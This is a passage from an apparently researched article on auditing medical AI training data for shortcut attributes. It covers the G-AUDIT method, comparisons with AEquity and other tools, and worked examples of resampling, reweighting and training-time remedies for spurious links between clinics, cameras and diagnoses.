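A simple decision tree, which a laptop can train in seconds, ranked the attributes much as a test of a trained neural network did. This is the best evidence in the three audits that detectability measures what it should. An auditor with a table of patient data could therefore get a similar ranking before anyone had built the mortality model. The comparison may make G-AUDIT look slightly better than it is, because any method would detect a placeholder such as a negative temperature. Repeating the comparison without the missing-value columns would be informative.

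A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean a worse surrogate. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is usually a strong method for tables, but its results correlated least with SPLIT. It may have detected attributes that the FT-Transformer had discarded because they did not help predict death. Drenkow and colleagues found that the results did not always follow the strength of the model, and they suggest using a small group of models of varying complexity. The auditor would then need to look more closely at any attribute that only one model could detect before dismissing it.

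The worst-case loss of up to 0.2 AUC for some of these attributes assumes that a model can detect them perfectly. This is more realistic here than for photographs, because developers may include the attribute itself as an input column. The written results list the most detectable attributes but don't identify those with the highest utility. A missing temperature is easy to detect, but it would be a serious concern only if it also helped to predict death.

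### From a flagged attribute to a failing model

Nobody has yet shown that a deployed model failed because of an attribute that G-AUDIT flagged. The only measured losses of accuracy came from marks that the researchers had added. The comparisons with SPLIT and with Harrigian's study show that different methods find much the same information in the data or in a model. Drenkow and colleagues write that domain experts confirmed the risks, but they don't describe how the experts did so.

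Nobody has a full list of the real shortcuts in ISIC 2019 or MIMIC-III, so it is also impossible to count G-AUDIT's false alarms or the shortcuts it missed.

The public skin images would allow a direct test of the flags on year, height and width, similar to the experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates of two hospitals. Researchers could draw two training sets from ISIC 2019 with the same size and overall cancer rate. In one, the cancer rate would differ between the original collections as much as it does now, and in the other it would be equal. They would train the same kind of network on each set and test both networks on photographs from a clinic that had contributed to neither set. If the first network scored higher than the second on its own held-out images but lower at the new clinic, the flags would have predicted a real failure.

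## What an audit misses and which other checks catch it

A dataset that passes an audit may still contain shortcuts. G-AUDIT scores only the attributes in the table, one at a time, against whatever label the dataset supplies. Most of its possible failures don't show up in the scatter plot. Other methods can catch many of these failures, but they have gaps too.

### Attributes nobody recorded

An audit can sometimes reveal an unrecorded attribute through a recorded one that correlates with it. In the skin audit, image width may have been a proxy for the clinic. But if staff use a ruler only for worrying lesions, there may be no recorded proxy for the ruler, in which case the plot would not reveal it.

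If the auditor already suspects rulers, someone can label a few hundred photographs by hand and train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier's mistakes will make the measured utility too low. Suppose half the lesions are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 80% of the malignant lesions and 20% of the benign ones. The ruler's utility is 0.28 bits. If the classifier mislabels a random 10% of the photographs, the measured utility falls to 0.17 bits. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes an audit of face photographs that is robust to errors in automatic labels and needs only 100 to 1,000 manual ones. That audit tests whether a dataset represents groups properly, so an auditor would have to adapt it to measure utility.

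A model trained on medical images together with text can do some of this labelling by scoring how well each photograph matches a phrase like "ruler" or "purple ink". The scores become a new column. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, cites work by Kim and colleagues that uses an image–text model to look for dataset bias concept by concept. This makes it easy to test dozens of ideas, though people still have to come up with them.

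Researchers can look for shortcuts that nobody has thought of by removing medically relevant features from images and measuring how well a model can still classify them. Pavlak and colleagues cite studies in which Bissoto and colleagues did this with images of skin lesions. If a network can tell malignant from benign with the lesion blanked out, the rest of the photograph must contain clues. The test needs no metadata, but it doesn't identify the clue, and some clues may be legitimate, such as sun damage on the surrounding skin. It would also miss anything confined to the blanked-out area, such as ink on the lesion.

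Another approach is to train a model that is easy to inspect. *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis* (2025) used a model that learns how much attention to give each sensor recording a person's walk. The attention pattern revealed a left-right confound in the dataset, which the researchers consider the study's most important result. They suggest training models on several sub-tasks within a dataset and looking for odd patterns in each. However, a lopsided preference is easier to notice among a few sensors than among the tens of thousands of pixels in an image.

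Some cues are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites earlier evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image where human experts see no sign of it. Its researchers had also found that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used cues to sex and race in MRI scans, even where a person could not interpret those cues. They found this by comparing the image regions that mattered for the disease with those that mattered for sex or race, which required records of sex and race.

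### Groups that are missing from the data

If every photograph in a dataset shows light skin, the skin-colour column has a single value and no entropy. Its raw utility and detectability are both zero, so it would appear in the corner of the plot with the least worrying attributes, even though a model trained on those photographs could fail badly on dark skin.

An audit can also easily overlook a small group. Suppose 2% of patients belong to a group in which half the lesions are malignant, versus 10% among everyone else. Knowing who belongs to the group provides only 0.014 bits of information about the diagnosis, out of a possible 0.49, because utility is an average over all patients and 98% of them are outside the group.

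The auditor can detect that a group is missing from the dataset only by comparing the dataset with an outside source. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that detecting bias in a whole test set requires a good estimate of how each feature is distributed in the target population. For a hospital, that estimate might come from its own patient records. The comparison can be as simple as setting two histograms side by side.

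Expert reviewers can also look for data that a collection lacks. In *State of abdominal CT datasets*, Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026) examined 45 public collections containing 47,049 CT studies, 75.3% of them from North America and Europe. Three evaluators rated the 22 larger collections for seven kinds of bias, and judged the risk of racial bias to be high in 16 and the risk of selection bias to be high in 15. Selection bias here means that the scans without the target disease cover too narrow a range, for example only healthy people. G-AUDIT has no score for this kind of bias, and a model trained on such a collection may never have had to distinguish a tumour from the conditions that resemble one.

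Human ratings are less repeatable than a calculation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the three evaluators' agreement was 0.82 for selection bias but only 0.20 for bias from when the data were collected. A fourth reviewer, working with a radiologist, settled the disagreements.

### AEquity

AEquity, a tool from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, addresses the case where a group is present but the data don't represent it well enough. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues described it in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in September 2025. The tool estimates how many samples a model needs to learn from each group, which they call the group's learnability. It works roughly as follows:

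1. Take a small sample of the data with equal numbers from each group.
2. Run it through the early layers of the model the developers plan to use, which turn each image or record into a list of numbers.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on increasing amounts of one group's data.
4. Plot the reconstruction error against the number of samples and fit a curve.
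5. Use the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, to estimate the sample size the group needs.

The resulting score, AEq, is the base-2 logarithm of that sample size, so a group that scores one point higher needs about twice as many samples. Each score applies to one group, one diagnosis and one model, and is meaningful only when compared with another group's score for the same diagnosis.

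The user then computes a score for the combined groups. If it is no higher than the separate scores, the groups are similar enough to learn together, and the problem is probably that one group has too few samples. Gulamali and colleagues call this sampling bias and recommend collecting equal numbers from each group. If combining the groups makes the data harder to learn, they call the problem complexity bias and recommend concentrating on the disadvantaged group.

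They tested this on chest X-rays from Black and white patients. AEquity analysed 1,024 images, half from each group, and its advice determined how the team built a training set of 30,000. For nine findings, the gap in AUC between the groups shrank by 29% to 96.5%. The AUCs behind three of those percentages show how much they can conceal:

| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after | Reported reduction in the gap |
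| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29.0% |

The result for atelectasis is impressive because Black patients gained 0.05 and white patients lost nothing. The largest percentage reduction was for cardiomegaly, where the gap was only about 0.01. For consolidation, the gap narrowed slightly, but the model got worse for everyone.

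These results came from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The gains were small with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate model, possibly because it left less to correct. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix of patients, so nothing changed. For the other five, the AUC for Black patients rose for three, by between 0.002 and 0.013, and fell by about 0.007 for two.

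AEquity can't assess a group with no samples, and it compares only groups that someone has defined. It also doesn't show why one group is harder to learn. Gulamali and colleagues give the example of patients whose disease is more advanced because they lacked access to care. AEquity could not confirm that cause without data on access. In Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*, the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, calls such tools "only part of the solution".

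G-AUDIT and AEquity are complementary. If skin colour had no link to malignancy in a dataset, as in ISIC 2019, G-AUDIT would give skin colour no utility, but AEquity could still show that the dataset needed more examples of lesions on dark skin.

### Labels that are wrong

G-AUDIT treats the label as the truth. The standard example of the danger is an algorithm that used health care costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

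An audit could find no problem with race in a dataset that uses cost as a measure of medical need. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 Black patients, of whom 400 are seriously ill, and 1,000 white patients, of whom 250 are. Half of the seriously ill Black patients and 80% of the seriously ill white patients have high costs, and no other patients do. Each group then has 200 high-cost patients, so race has zero utility for predicting cost. But a model that predicted cost perfectly would identify only 50% of the seriously ill Black patients, compared with 80% of the seriously ill white patients.

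Comparing the model's accuracy between the groups would not reveal this either, because the model predicts cost equally well for both. The auditor needs a second measure of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions, to check whether patients with the same label are equally sick.

AEquity can help choose between candidate labels. Using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, Gulamali and colleagues compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the scores of Black and white patients differed by 0.47, which corresponds to a sample size about 40% larger for one group than for the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, some difference remained with every label. The method picks the label with the smallest difference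 between groups, so it would not help much if all the candidates were distorted in the same way.

A second test, on a US national health survey, is less convincing. The label was death from any cause, and AEquity ranked death within five years above death within one year because Black and white participants' scores were closer together. Gulamali and colleagues report that choosing this label and collecting more data from Black participants reduced the racial gap by up to 80%. Some of the reduction may come from predicting a different outcome, and a hospital that needs to know who may die within a year can't switch to a five-year label. The decision to prioritise Black participants is also puzzling, because the published procedure prioritises the group with the higher score, and the printed scores were 7.0 for white participants and 6.6 for Black participants.

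Simple labelling errors can also be more common in some groups than in others. Gulamali and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which the label "No Finding" was wrong about equally often for each race and sex, but more often for patients over 80. If such errors changed the share of healthy labels among older patients, age would gain utility and G-AUDIT might flag it. The auditor could then mistake a labelling problem for a medical fact about old age. A second expert could tell the two apart by relabelling a sample from each age group.

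### Medical signs that score like shortcuts

G-AUDIT can also raise an alarm over a perfectly good sign of disease, such as age in the skin audit. But a high utility for age could also arise purely from how clinics recruited their patients, as in this invented dataset:

| | Aged 60 or over | Under 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist clinic | 240 of 600 malignant (40%) | 80 of 200 malignant (40%) |
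| General practice | 20 of 200 malignant (10%) | 60 of 600 malignant (10%) |
| Both | 260 of 800 malignant (32.5%) | 140 of 800 malignant (17.5%) |

Older patients have almost twice the cancer rate of younger ones in the pooled data, but age makes no difference within each clinic. An auditor who computed the utility of age separately for each clinic would get zero both times and know that recruitment explained the link. A real effect of age should appear in both clinics. ISIC 2019 probably contains both a real age effect and one created by recruitment.

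Ventilation in intensive care is harder to judge. Drenkow and colleagues took their variables from the SAPS II severity score, which includes ventilator use, so doctors already accept it as a sign of how ill a patient is. But what it indicates depends on local practice. One hospital might ventilate only patients whose lungs are failing, while another also ventilates everyone for a few hours after heart surgery. Ventilated patients in the second hospital would on average be much less likely to die, so a model trained in the first would overestimate their risk.

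Comparing the death rate of ventilated patients across hospitals can test whether the link between ventilation and death holds beyond a single hospital. Neither G-AUDIT nor any other tool can test this using MIMIC-III alone, because all its records come from one hospital in Boston.

### Attributes that matter only in combination

Two attributes can each have zero utility and still predict the diagnosis together. For example, a hospital might have two cameras. In 2018, camera A is in the cancer referral room, where 90% of lesions are malignant, and camera B is in a general room, where 10% are. At the start of 2019, staff swap them. If each camera takes the same number of photographs each year, half of the lesions are malignant for each camera over the two years, and for each year across both cameras. An audit would therefore give zero utility to both camera and year, although together they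 identify the room.

Someone who knew both could tell which room the photograph came from and predict the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time. The joint utility is 0.53 bits. If a software update at the end of 2018 slightly changed the colours, a network could learn this shortcut from the images.

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use a branch of information theory that deals with such cases. It splits the information that two variables A and B together provide about a label Y into four parts:

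MI(Y;A,B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Information is redundant if either variable alone provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. In the camera example, all 0.53 bits are synergistic. In the skin audit, most of the information in image width and image height is probably redundant, because both reveal the same camera.

Halder and colleagues apply this to a different problem, measuring the advantage a shortcut has over the real evidence. They divide the image features into core ones, such as a bird, and spurious ones, such as the background, and use the information unique to the background as their measure. In Waterbirds, a standard non-medical test dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water, this unique information was much larger than any information in the birds. When the team reweighted the data to weaken the link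 between bird and background, it fell sharply, and accuracy improved on the hardest groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

This would fill a gap in G-AUDIT, whose utility score does not account for how much the signs of disease already reveal. But someone must first separate the core features from the spurious ones, which is feasible for a bird and its background but much harder when a camera changes the colour of both the lesion and the skin.

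To find synergy between recorded attributes, the auditor can compute utility for every pair, which needs no model training. The seven skin attributes make 21 pairs and the 40 intensive care attributes make 780. Testing 780 pairs at a 5% significance level would produce about 39 false alarms even if no pair had any real link to death, so the auditor would need a stricter cut-off. Pairs also have many categories. The 18 age bins and six skin types make 108 combinations, some of them almost empty.

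### Weak surrogates and large pretrained models

A low detectability score may only mean that the surrogate model was too weak to detect the attribute, as probably happened with body location in the skin audit. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of medical images, and such a model may detect cues that a ResNet18 trained for ten passes over the data does not.

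The clearest evidence comes from pathology, where De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public foundation models on tissue images. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, through staining and other differences. Biological features outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models made errors, they tended to confuse one cancer type with another from the same centre.

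A model that encodes the centre an image came from won't necessarily use it for a diagnosis, but it can learn to if the centre helps predict the training labels. An auditor should therefore measure detectability with the foundation model the developers intend to use. This can take less compute than G-AUDIT's own procedure, because the auditor runs each image through the frozen model once, then trains one small layer per attribute on the stored output. If the resulting score is much higher than the original surrogate's, the higher score is the safer one to plot.

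A hospital adapting a foundation model may audit the 5,000 images it uses, but the original training might have used millions of images from elsewhere. The audit doesn't cover any shortcuts the model learned from those images, and better surrogates can't solve this problem.

### Checks on the trained model

Once a model exists, developers can look directly for groups of patients it serves badly. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, published in 2024 by Adarsh Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes one such method. It first finds the part of the test data on which the model does worst. It then searches for simple descriptions of those patients, such as an age range combined with a diagnosis, and checks whether the model does worse on everyone who fits the description. The team demonstrated the method on a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. Subbaswamy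 and co-author Nicholas Petrick also co-wrote the G-AUDIT paper.

Subgroup search is better suited than G-AUDIT to combinations of attributes. It can also reveal a shortcut by finding patients for whom the shortcut fails. In the imaginary two-clinic example, the model recognises only the ruler and camera, so its AUC within the general practice is 0.5, and a search that included the clinic as an attribute would probably find this failure. But the search can define groups only by recorded facts, and it can't test a group that has too few patients in the test data or none at all.

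Later work tries to automate more of the process. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) introduces ModelAuditor, in which software agents discuss how to test a model. In one exchange, both agents chose sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model correctly identifies, then compared the reasons for measures that only one of them had listed. To test whether ModelAuditor could recognise sampling bias as a risk in chest X-rays and suggest a remedy, the team trained four networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images. An agent could help a hospital without a statistician start an audit, but someone would still have to check its advice.

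In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Cathy Ong Ly and colleagues estimated how far models' accuracy would drop in new hospitals, using no data from those hospitals. Across 13 datasets, including X-rays, heart tracings, discharge summaries and lung sounds, they found that shortcuts from how the data were acquired inflated measured performance by up to 20% on average. Their corrected estimate came within 4% of the true external accuracy on average.

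That estimate is closer to what a hospital wants to know than G-AUDIT's worst-case loss, which assumes the shortcut reverses completely. It doesn't identify the attribute responsible, so it would work well alongside G-AUDIT. Errors on individual datasets could also be much larger than the 4% average, and a correction for acquisition differences may not help if the new hospital has a different mix of patients.

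Few developers run any of these checks. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them.

### Why a new hospital's data still matter

An audit is most useful before training because the developers can still change what data they collect. It can also improve the later test at an outside hospital. If image width ranks high, the developers know to choose a hospital with different cameras, because a test at a hospital with the same cameras and referral pattern might not reveal the shortcut.

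The auditor can also run the utility calculation on the outside test set. Mutual information doesn't show the direction of a link, so a ruler that appears mostly beside cancers gets the same score as one that appears mostly beside harmless moles. The auditor should therefore compare the cancer rates with and without rulers in the two datasets. If the rates match, a good result on the outside data is only weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on rulers.

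Another useful check is whether the outside test data overlap with the training data. Danaei and colleagues found that 51% of the cases in their 45 CT collections were reused from other collections. CT-ORG, for example, takes 94% of its cases from an older liver collection called LiTS. A team that trained a model on LiTS and used CT-ORG as an external test could be testing the model largely on scans it was trained on. G-AUDIT would not detect this overlap because it examines one dataset at a time.

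Even a perfect audit could not replace the outside test, because an audit describes only links within the data a developer already has. It contains no information about a scanner the new hospital bought last month, a disease common only there, or doctors who will ignore the model's warnings. Two models trained on the same data can also rely on different features and fail in different places.

Testing a model's accuracy on outside data does not show whether patients benefit from it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared or approved by the FDA to registered prospective trials. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. With so little testing of patient outcomes, a developer could be tempted to present a clean dataset audit as proof of safety, though it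 doesn't prove that a device is safe.

### Is G-AUDIT the first method of its kind?

Drenkow and colleagues say that G-AUDIT is the first fully quantitative method of its kind, and that the closest earlier methods consider only patient attributes, such as age or sex. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the group's 2023 paper, in which Pavlak and colleagues ranked the data source and the presence of rulers, which are not patient attributes, and called their method "a first technique" for quantitatively screening medical image datasets.

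That paper also cites two related earlier studies. In 2022, O'Brien and colleagues, including Unberath, used mutual information to study how robust skin-cancer networks were to differences in age, sex, image hue and saturation. In 2021, Reimers and colleagues used statistical tests of dependence to check whether skin-lesion networks relied on particular attributes. Pavlak and colleagues describe the 2021 study as the closest work to their own. Both studies examined trained models, so neither is quite a dataset audit.

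Halder and colleagues measured spuriousness in a dataset and posted their work in July 2024, eight months before the G-AUDIT preprint. They claim theirs is the first information-theoretic formalisation of it, but they did not test it on medical data. Gulamali and colleagues submitted the AEquity paper in January 2025, also before the preprint, but AEquity doesn't measure whether the data reveal an attribute.

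It seems fair to say that none of these earlier methods combines utility and detectability in one procedure for medical images, text and tables, as G-AUDIT does. The preprint's discussion claims too much when it describes G-AUDIT as the first principled quantitative approach to analysing training and evaluation data.

No independent team appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism of G-AUDIT by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because the journal article is only a few months old and the code does not seem to be public. A replication on ISIC 2019 would be most informative if it varied the choices that the preprint does not specify or that could distort the scores. These include which entropy is used as the maximum, how wide the bins are, and whether the surrogates' predictions are scored within each diagnosis or pooled. The ranking would be much easier to trust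 if year, height and width still ranked highest under every choice.

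## What to do about a flagged attribute

Developers can deal with a flagged attribute in four steps:

1. Ask a clinician whether the attribute has a valid link to the label.
2. If it doesn't, test whether a trained model relies on it.
3. If the model does, choose a remedy, apply it and audit the data again.
4. Test the retrained model on data from another site.

This order puts the easier steps first. Developers can skip the test in step 2 if the remedy takes almost no effort, as with cropping a ruler from the edge of a photograph. If the clinics are still collecting data, changing what they collect may take less work than any later repair.

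### Is the link valid?

If the link is causal, Drenkow and colleagues regard the attribute as useful, and removing it would make the model worse. The clinician should also consider whether the link would hold in other hospitals, because the link with ventilation may not.

Some links between an attribute and a diagnosis are partly valid. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sex, which is a causal factor in breast cancer, and recommends matching the model's reliance on such an attribute to its true causal effect. If age predicts cancer partly because a specialist clinic recruited older patients, the developers should correct for the difference between the clinics but keep the medical effect of age.

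### Does a trained model use it?

Suppose the attribute is the clinic in the earlier hypothetical dataset, where 300 of 500 lesions are malignant at clinic 1 and 50 of 500 at clinic 2. The developers train a model and set aside test photographs with the same proportions. They then score it on two subsets:

| Test subset | Malignant lesions from | Benign lesions from | AUC of a model that recognises only the clinic |
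| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link holds | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | 1 |
| Link broken | Clinic 2 | Clinic 1 | 0 |

A model that ignored the clinic would score about the same on both subsets if the lesions were equally hard to diagnose. They might not be, because clinic 2's few cancers could be at an earlier stage. To check, the developers can train a second model on data in which both clinics have the same cancer rate. If its score falls just as much on the second subset, the lesions there are probably harder to diagnose.

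When the cue is an object in the picture, editing the picture gives a cleaner test. Developers can add or erase a ruler in a photograph and see whether the predicted risk changes. The lesion stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain any change. DeGrave and colleagues did this with markers on chest X-rays.

SPLIT can't replace these tests, because it shows only what a model encodes.

If the model does not rely on the attribute, the developers can leave the data unchanged, but they should repeat the test for the next model they train.

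### Why deleting the column does nothing

Deleting the "clinic" or "image width" column from the spreadsheet can't change what an image model learns, because the model never receives the spreadsheet. In the skin audit, the images still contained information about their original width after resizing.

Deleting a column matters more in tabular data, where the model may use that column as an input. Even then, other columns can reveal the same information. Withholding the column from the model but keeping it on file is better, because without it nobody can repeat the audit or compare error rates between groups.

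### Collecting data that break the link

The most direct remedy is to collect more of the underrepresented cases, which here are benign lesions from clinic 1 and malignant ones from clinic 2. To bring both clinics to a cancer rate of 35%, the developers would need about 357 more benign lesions from clinic 1 and 192 more malignant ones from clinic 2. Only a tenth of clinic 2's lesions are malignant, so its staff would have to photograph about 1,920 more lesions to find that many cancers.

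Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that targeted collection and expert labelling can be too expensive, or impossible for rare conditions. They used diffusion models, a type of image generator, to create extra training examples of underrepresented conditions and groups. This is risky when the flagged attribute is the clinic, because a generator trained on the same photographs could learn to draw clinic 1's rulers beside cancers.

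Data from a new hospital can also bring new problems. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group at the first hospital. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

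Adding another hospital's data was more likely to improve accuracy for a group when it brought the model's predicted rate of the outcome closer to the group's true rate. Choosing a hospital with a higher proportion of that group, more patients from it, or patients more like those at the first hospital did not reliably improve accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match observed rates. They recommend combining this with careful selection of data, but their results were mixed. Recalibration improved the best, median and worst results for white patients, but increased the worst loss for Black patients from 4.1 points to 5.9.

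The study measured accuracy for racial groups, so it doesn't show how well new data remove a shortcut. The closest evidence is the chest X-ray experiment by Zech and colleagues. The misleading gap between internal and external scores largely disappeared when both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

### Resampling the two clinics

If new data are unavailable, the developers can equalise the cancer rates by discarding some of the photographs they have. To make one third of the lesions malignant at each clinic, they would keep these:

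| | Malignant | Benign | Total | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic 1 | 100 of 300 | 200 of 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Clinic 2 | 50 of 50 | 100 of 450 | 150 | 350 |
| Both | 150 of 350 | 300 of 650 | 450 | 550 |

The entropy of the label is now 0.918 bits both overall and within each clinic, so the utility is 0.918 − 0.918 = 0, down from 0.214. A model that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.5 on these photographs, compared with 0.77 before.

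The cameras have not changed, so a surrogate that correctly identified the clinic in 90% of photographs would still do so. It would remove 52% of the uncertainty about the clinic, compared with 53% before, because clinic 1 now supplies two thirds of the photographs. The point for the clinic therefore moves from the high-utility, high-detectability corner of the plot to the low-utility, high-detectability corner. A model could still recognise the clinic, but that alone would not help it predict the label.

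This discards 55% of the photographs, including 200 of the 350 cancers. Other target rates discard fewer. At 60%, the developers could keep all of clinic 1's photographs and 83 of clinic 2's, a total of 583 that includes all 350 cancers. But only 33 benign lesions from clinic 2 would remain, and the model would learn from data in which cancer was far more common than in most clinics, so its predicted risks would need recalibrating.

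Reweighting avoids discarding anything. Each photograph gets a weight that determines how much an error on it counts in training. To give both clinics a weighted cancer rate of 35%, the weights would be:

| | Malignant | Benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic 1 | 0.58 | 1.63 |
| Clinic 2 | 3.5 | 0.72 |

The weighted utility is again zero, but clinic 2's 50 cancers now have the same total weight as clinic 1's 300. A mislabelled or unusual cancer from clinic 2 therefore counts six times as much as one from clinic 1. The 350 weighted cancers are equivalent to about 171 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size.

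After either remedy, the auditor should rescore every attribute. If clinic 1's staff put rulers only beside worrying lesions, the ruler would still predict cancer even though the clinic no longer did. Neither remedy works if a combination is missing altogether, as in the COVID-19 datasets.

### A multistage trial with mixed results

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An tested a form of reweighting on hospital records of patients with diabetes. Their framework, published in JMIR AI in August 2026, has stages for poorly represented groups, proxies, data quality and changes over time. They trained on 81,563 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and tested on 20,203 stays by other patients.

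The baseline was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The modified version added features recording which values were missing and weighted patients to bring the racial mix closer to that of a target population. Neither model received race as an input. The team then trained and tested both versions on a separate set of synthetic Medicare claims.

| Measure | Better if | Diabetes records, baseline → modified | Synthetic claims, baseline → modified |
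| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | higher | 0.648 → 0.640 | 0.798 → 0.796 |
| Macro F1 | higher | 0.514 → 0.546 | 0.575 → 0.583 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.231 → 0.213 | 0.187 → 0.183 |
| Demographic parity difference | lower | 0.206 → 0.124 | 0.693 → 0.730 |
| Equalized odds ratio | higher | 0.444 → 0.291 | 0.656 → 0.625 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The demographic parity difference is the largest gap between racial groups in the share of patients the model flags. In this study, the equalized odds ratio is the lowest group sensitivity divided by the highest.

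On the diabetes records, the shares of patients flagged in each group were more similar with the modified model than with the baseline, but the modified model was less even across groups in finding the patients who actually returned. The share of returning patients it found in its worst group was only 29% of the share it found in its best group, with a wide 95% confidence interval (9.7% to 54.5%) because some groups were small. On the synthetic claims, both fairness measures got slightly worse.

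The better Brier score is also less useful than it looks, because predicting the average risk of 11% for every patient would score 0.099, much better than either forest. Training for both forests gave extra weight to the rare readmissions, which probably inflated the predicted risks.

Another component sent the 1% of records with unusual data to the modified model and the rest to the baseline. It gave almost the same results as the baseline alone. The team did not run the stages for proxies and changes over time, partly because the diabetes data did not record the year or the hospital. They also did not test the missing-value features and the weights separately, so it is unclear which produced the improvements.

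The results may have been mixed partly because the weights depended only on race, not on race and outcome together. In the two-clinic example, doubling the weight of every photograph from clinic 2 would leave the cancer rates at 60% and 10%. Such weights can correct a group's share of the data, but they don't remove the link between group and label.

### Removing the cue from the image

Developers can crop out a cue at the edge of an image, or mask a cue that is in a known place. They should mask the same area in every image, because if they covered only the rulers, the black rectangles would mark the same photographs that the rulers had.

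*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) cites work in which masking everything outside the lungs improved COVID-19 detection. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap*, however, cropping to the lungs was not enough.

Standardising makes images from different equipment more alike. For example, *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* describes one retinal collection whose camera covers 60 degrees of the eye and another whose camera covers 45. Cropping the wider images to 45 degrees would remove that difference, but it would also remove any signs of disease near the edge. Differences in colour and sharpness would remain.

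Editing subtler cues has had little success. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes networks that alter X-rays to hide the patient's age and sex. The spread of AUC between patient groups did not differ significantly across six strategies, which included balanced sampling and no change at all (p = 0.32). A convolutional editing network produced the lowest AUC for the worst-served group.

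A gentler option is augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to make a cue less reliable. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this improved fairness and made race and other demographics harder for models to detect. Random changes to colour might similarly make it harder for a model to detect which camera took an image, but they could also hide the colours that distinguish a melanoma.

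After altering images to remove a cue, the auditor should train new surrogates on them. The alteration should lower the attribute's detectability, whereas resampling lowers its utility. If detectability stays high, the images still contain the cue.

### Penalising dependence during training

Developers can also leave the data as they are and change how the model learns. In adversarial training, they train a second network to predict the attribute from the main model's internal representation. They train the main model to diagnose correctly while making the second network's predictions fail. Another method, GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

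Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to compare these methods with ordinary training, resampling and other methods. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. In an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart, the share of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close that gap while keeping AUC similar, but fairer models were often worse on other measures, such as calibration.

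Forcing a model to discard all information about an attribute can make it less accurate. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model must predict disease in the same share of every group, even if the groups have different disease rates. In the two-clinic example, a model that called 35% of lesions malignant at each clinic would, even if the cancers were obvious, miss at least 125 of the 300 at clinic 1 and raise at least 125 false alarms at clinic 2.

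The alternative is to remove the information separately within each diagnosis, so that malignant lesions from the two clinics look alike to the model and so do benign ones. The cancer rates can then differ. Parikh and colleagues tried both versions on chest X-rays after removing half of the women with the disease from the data. These are the results for edema, or fluid in the lungs:

| | Ordinary training | Sex information removed overall | Removed within each diagnosis |
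| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC for edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUC for recognising sex from the representation | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates between the sexes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in calibration between the sexes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

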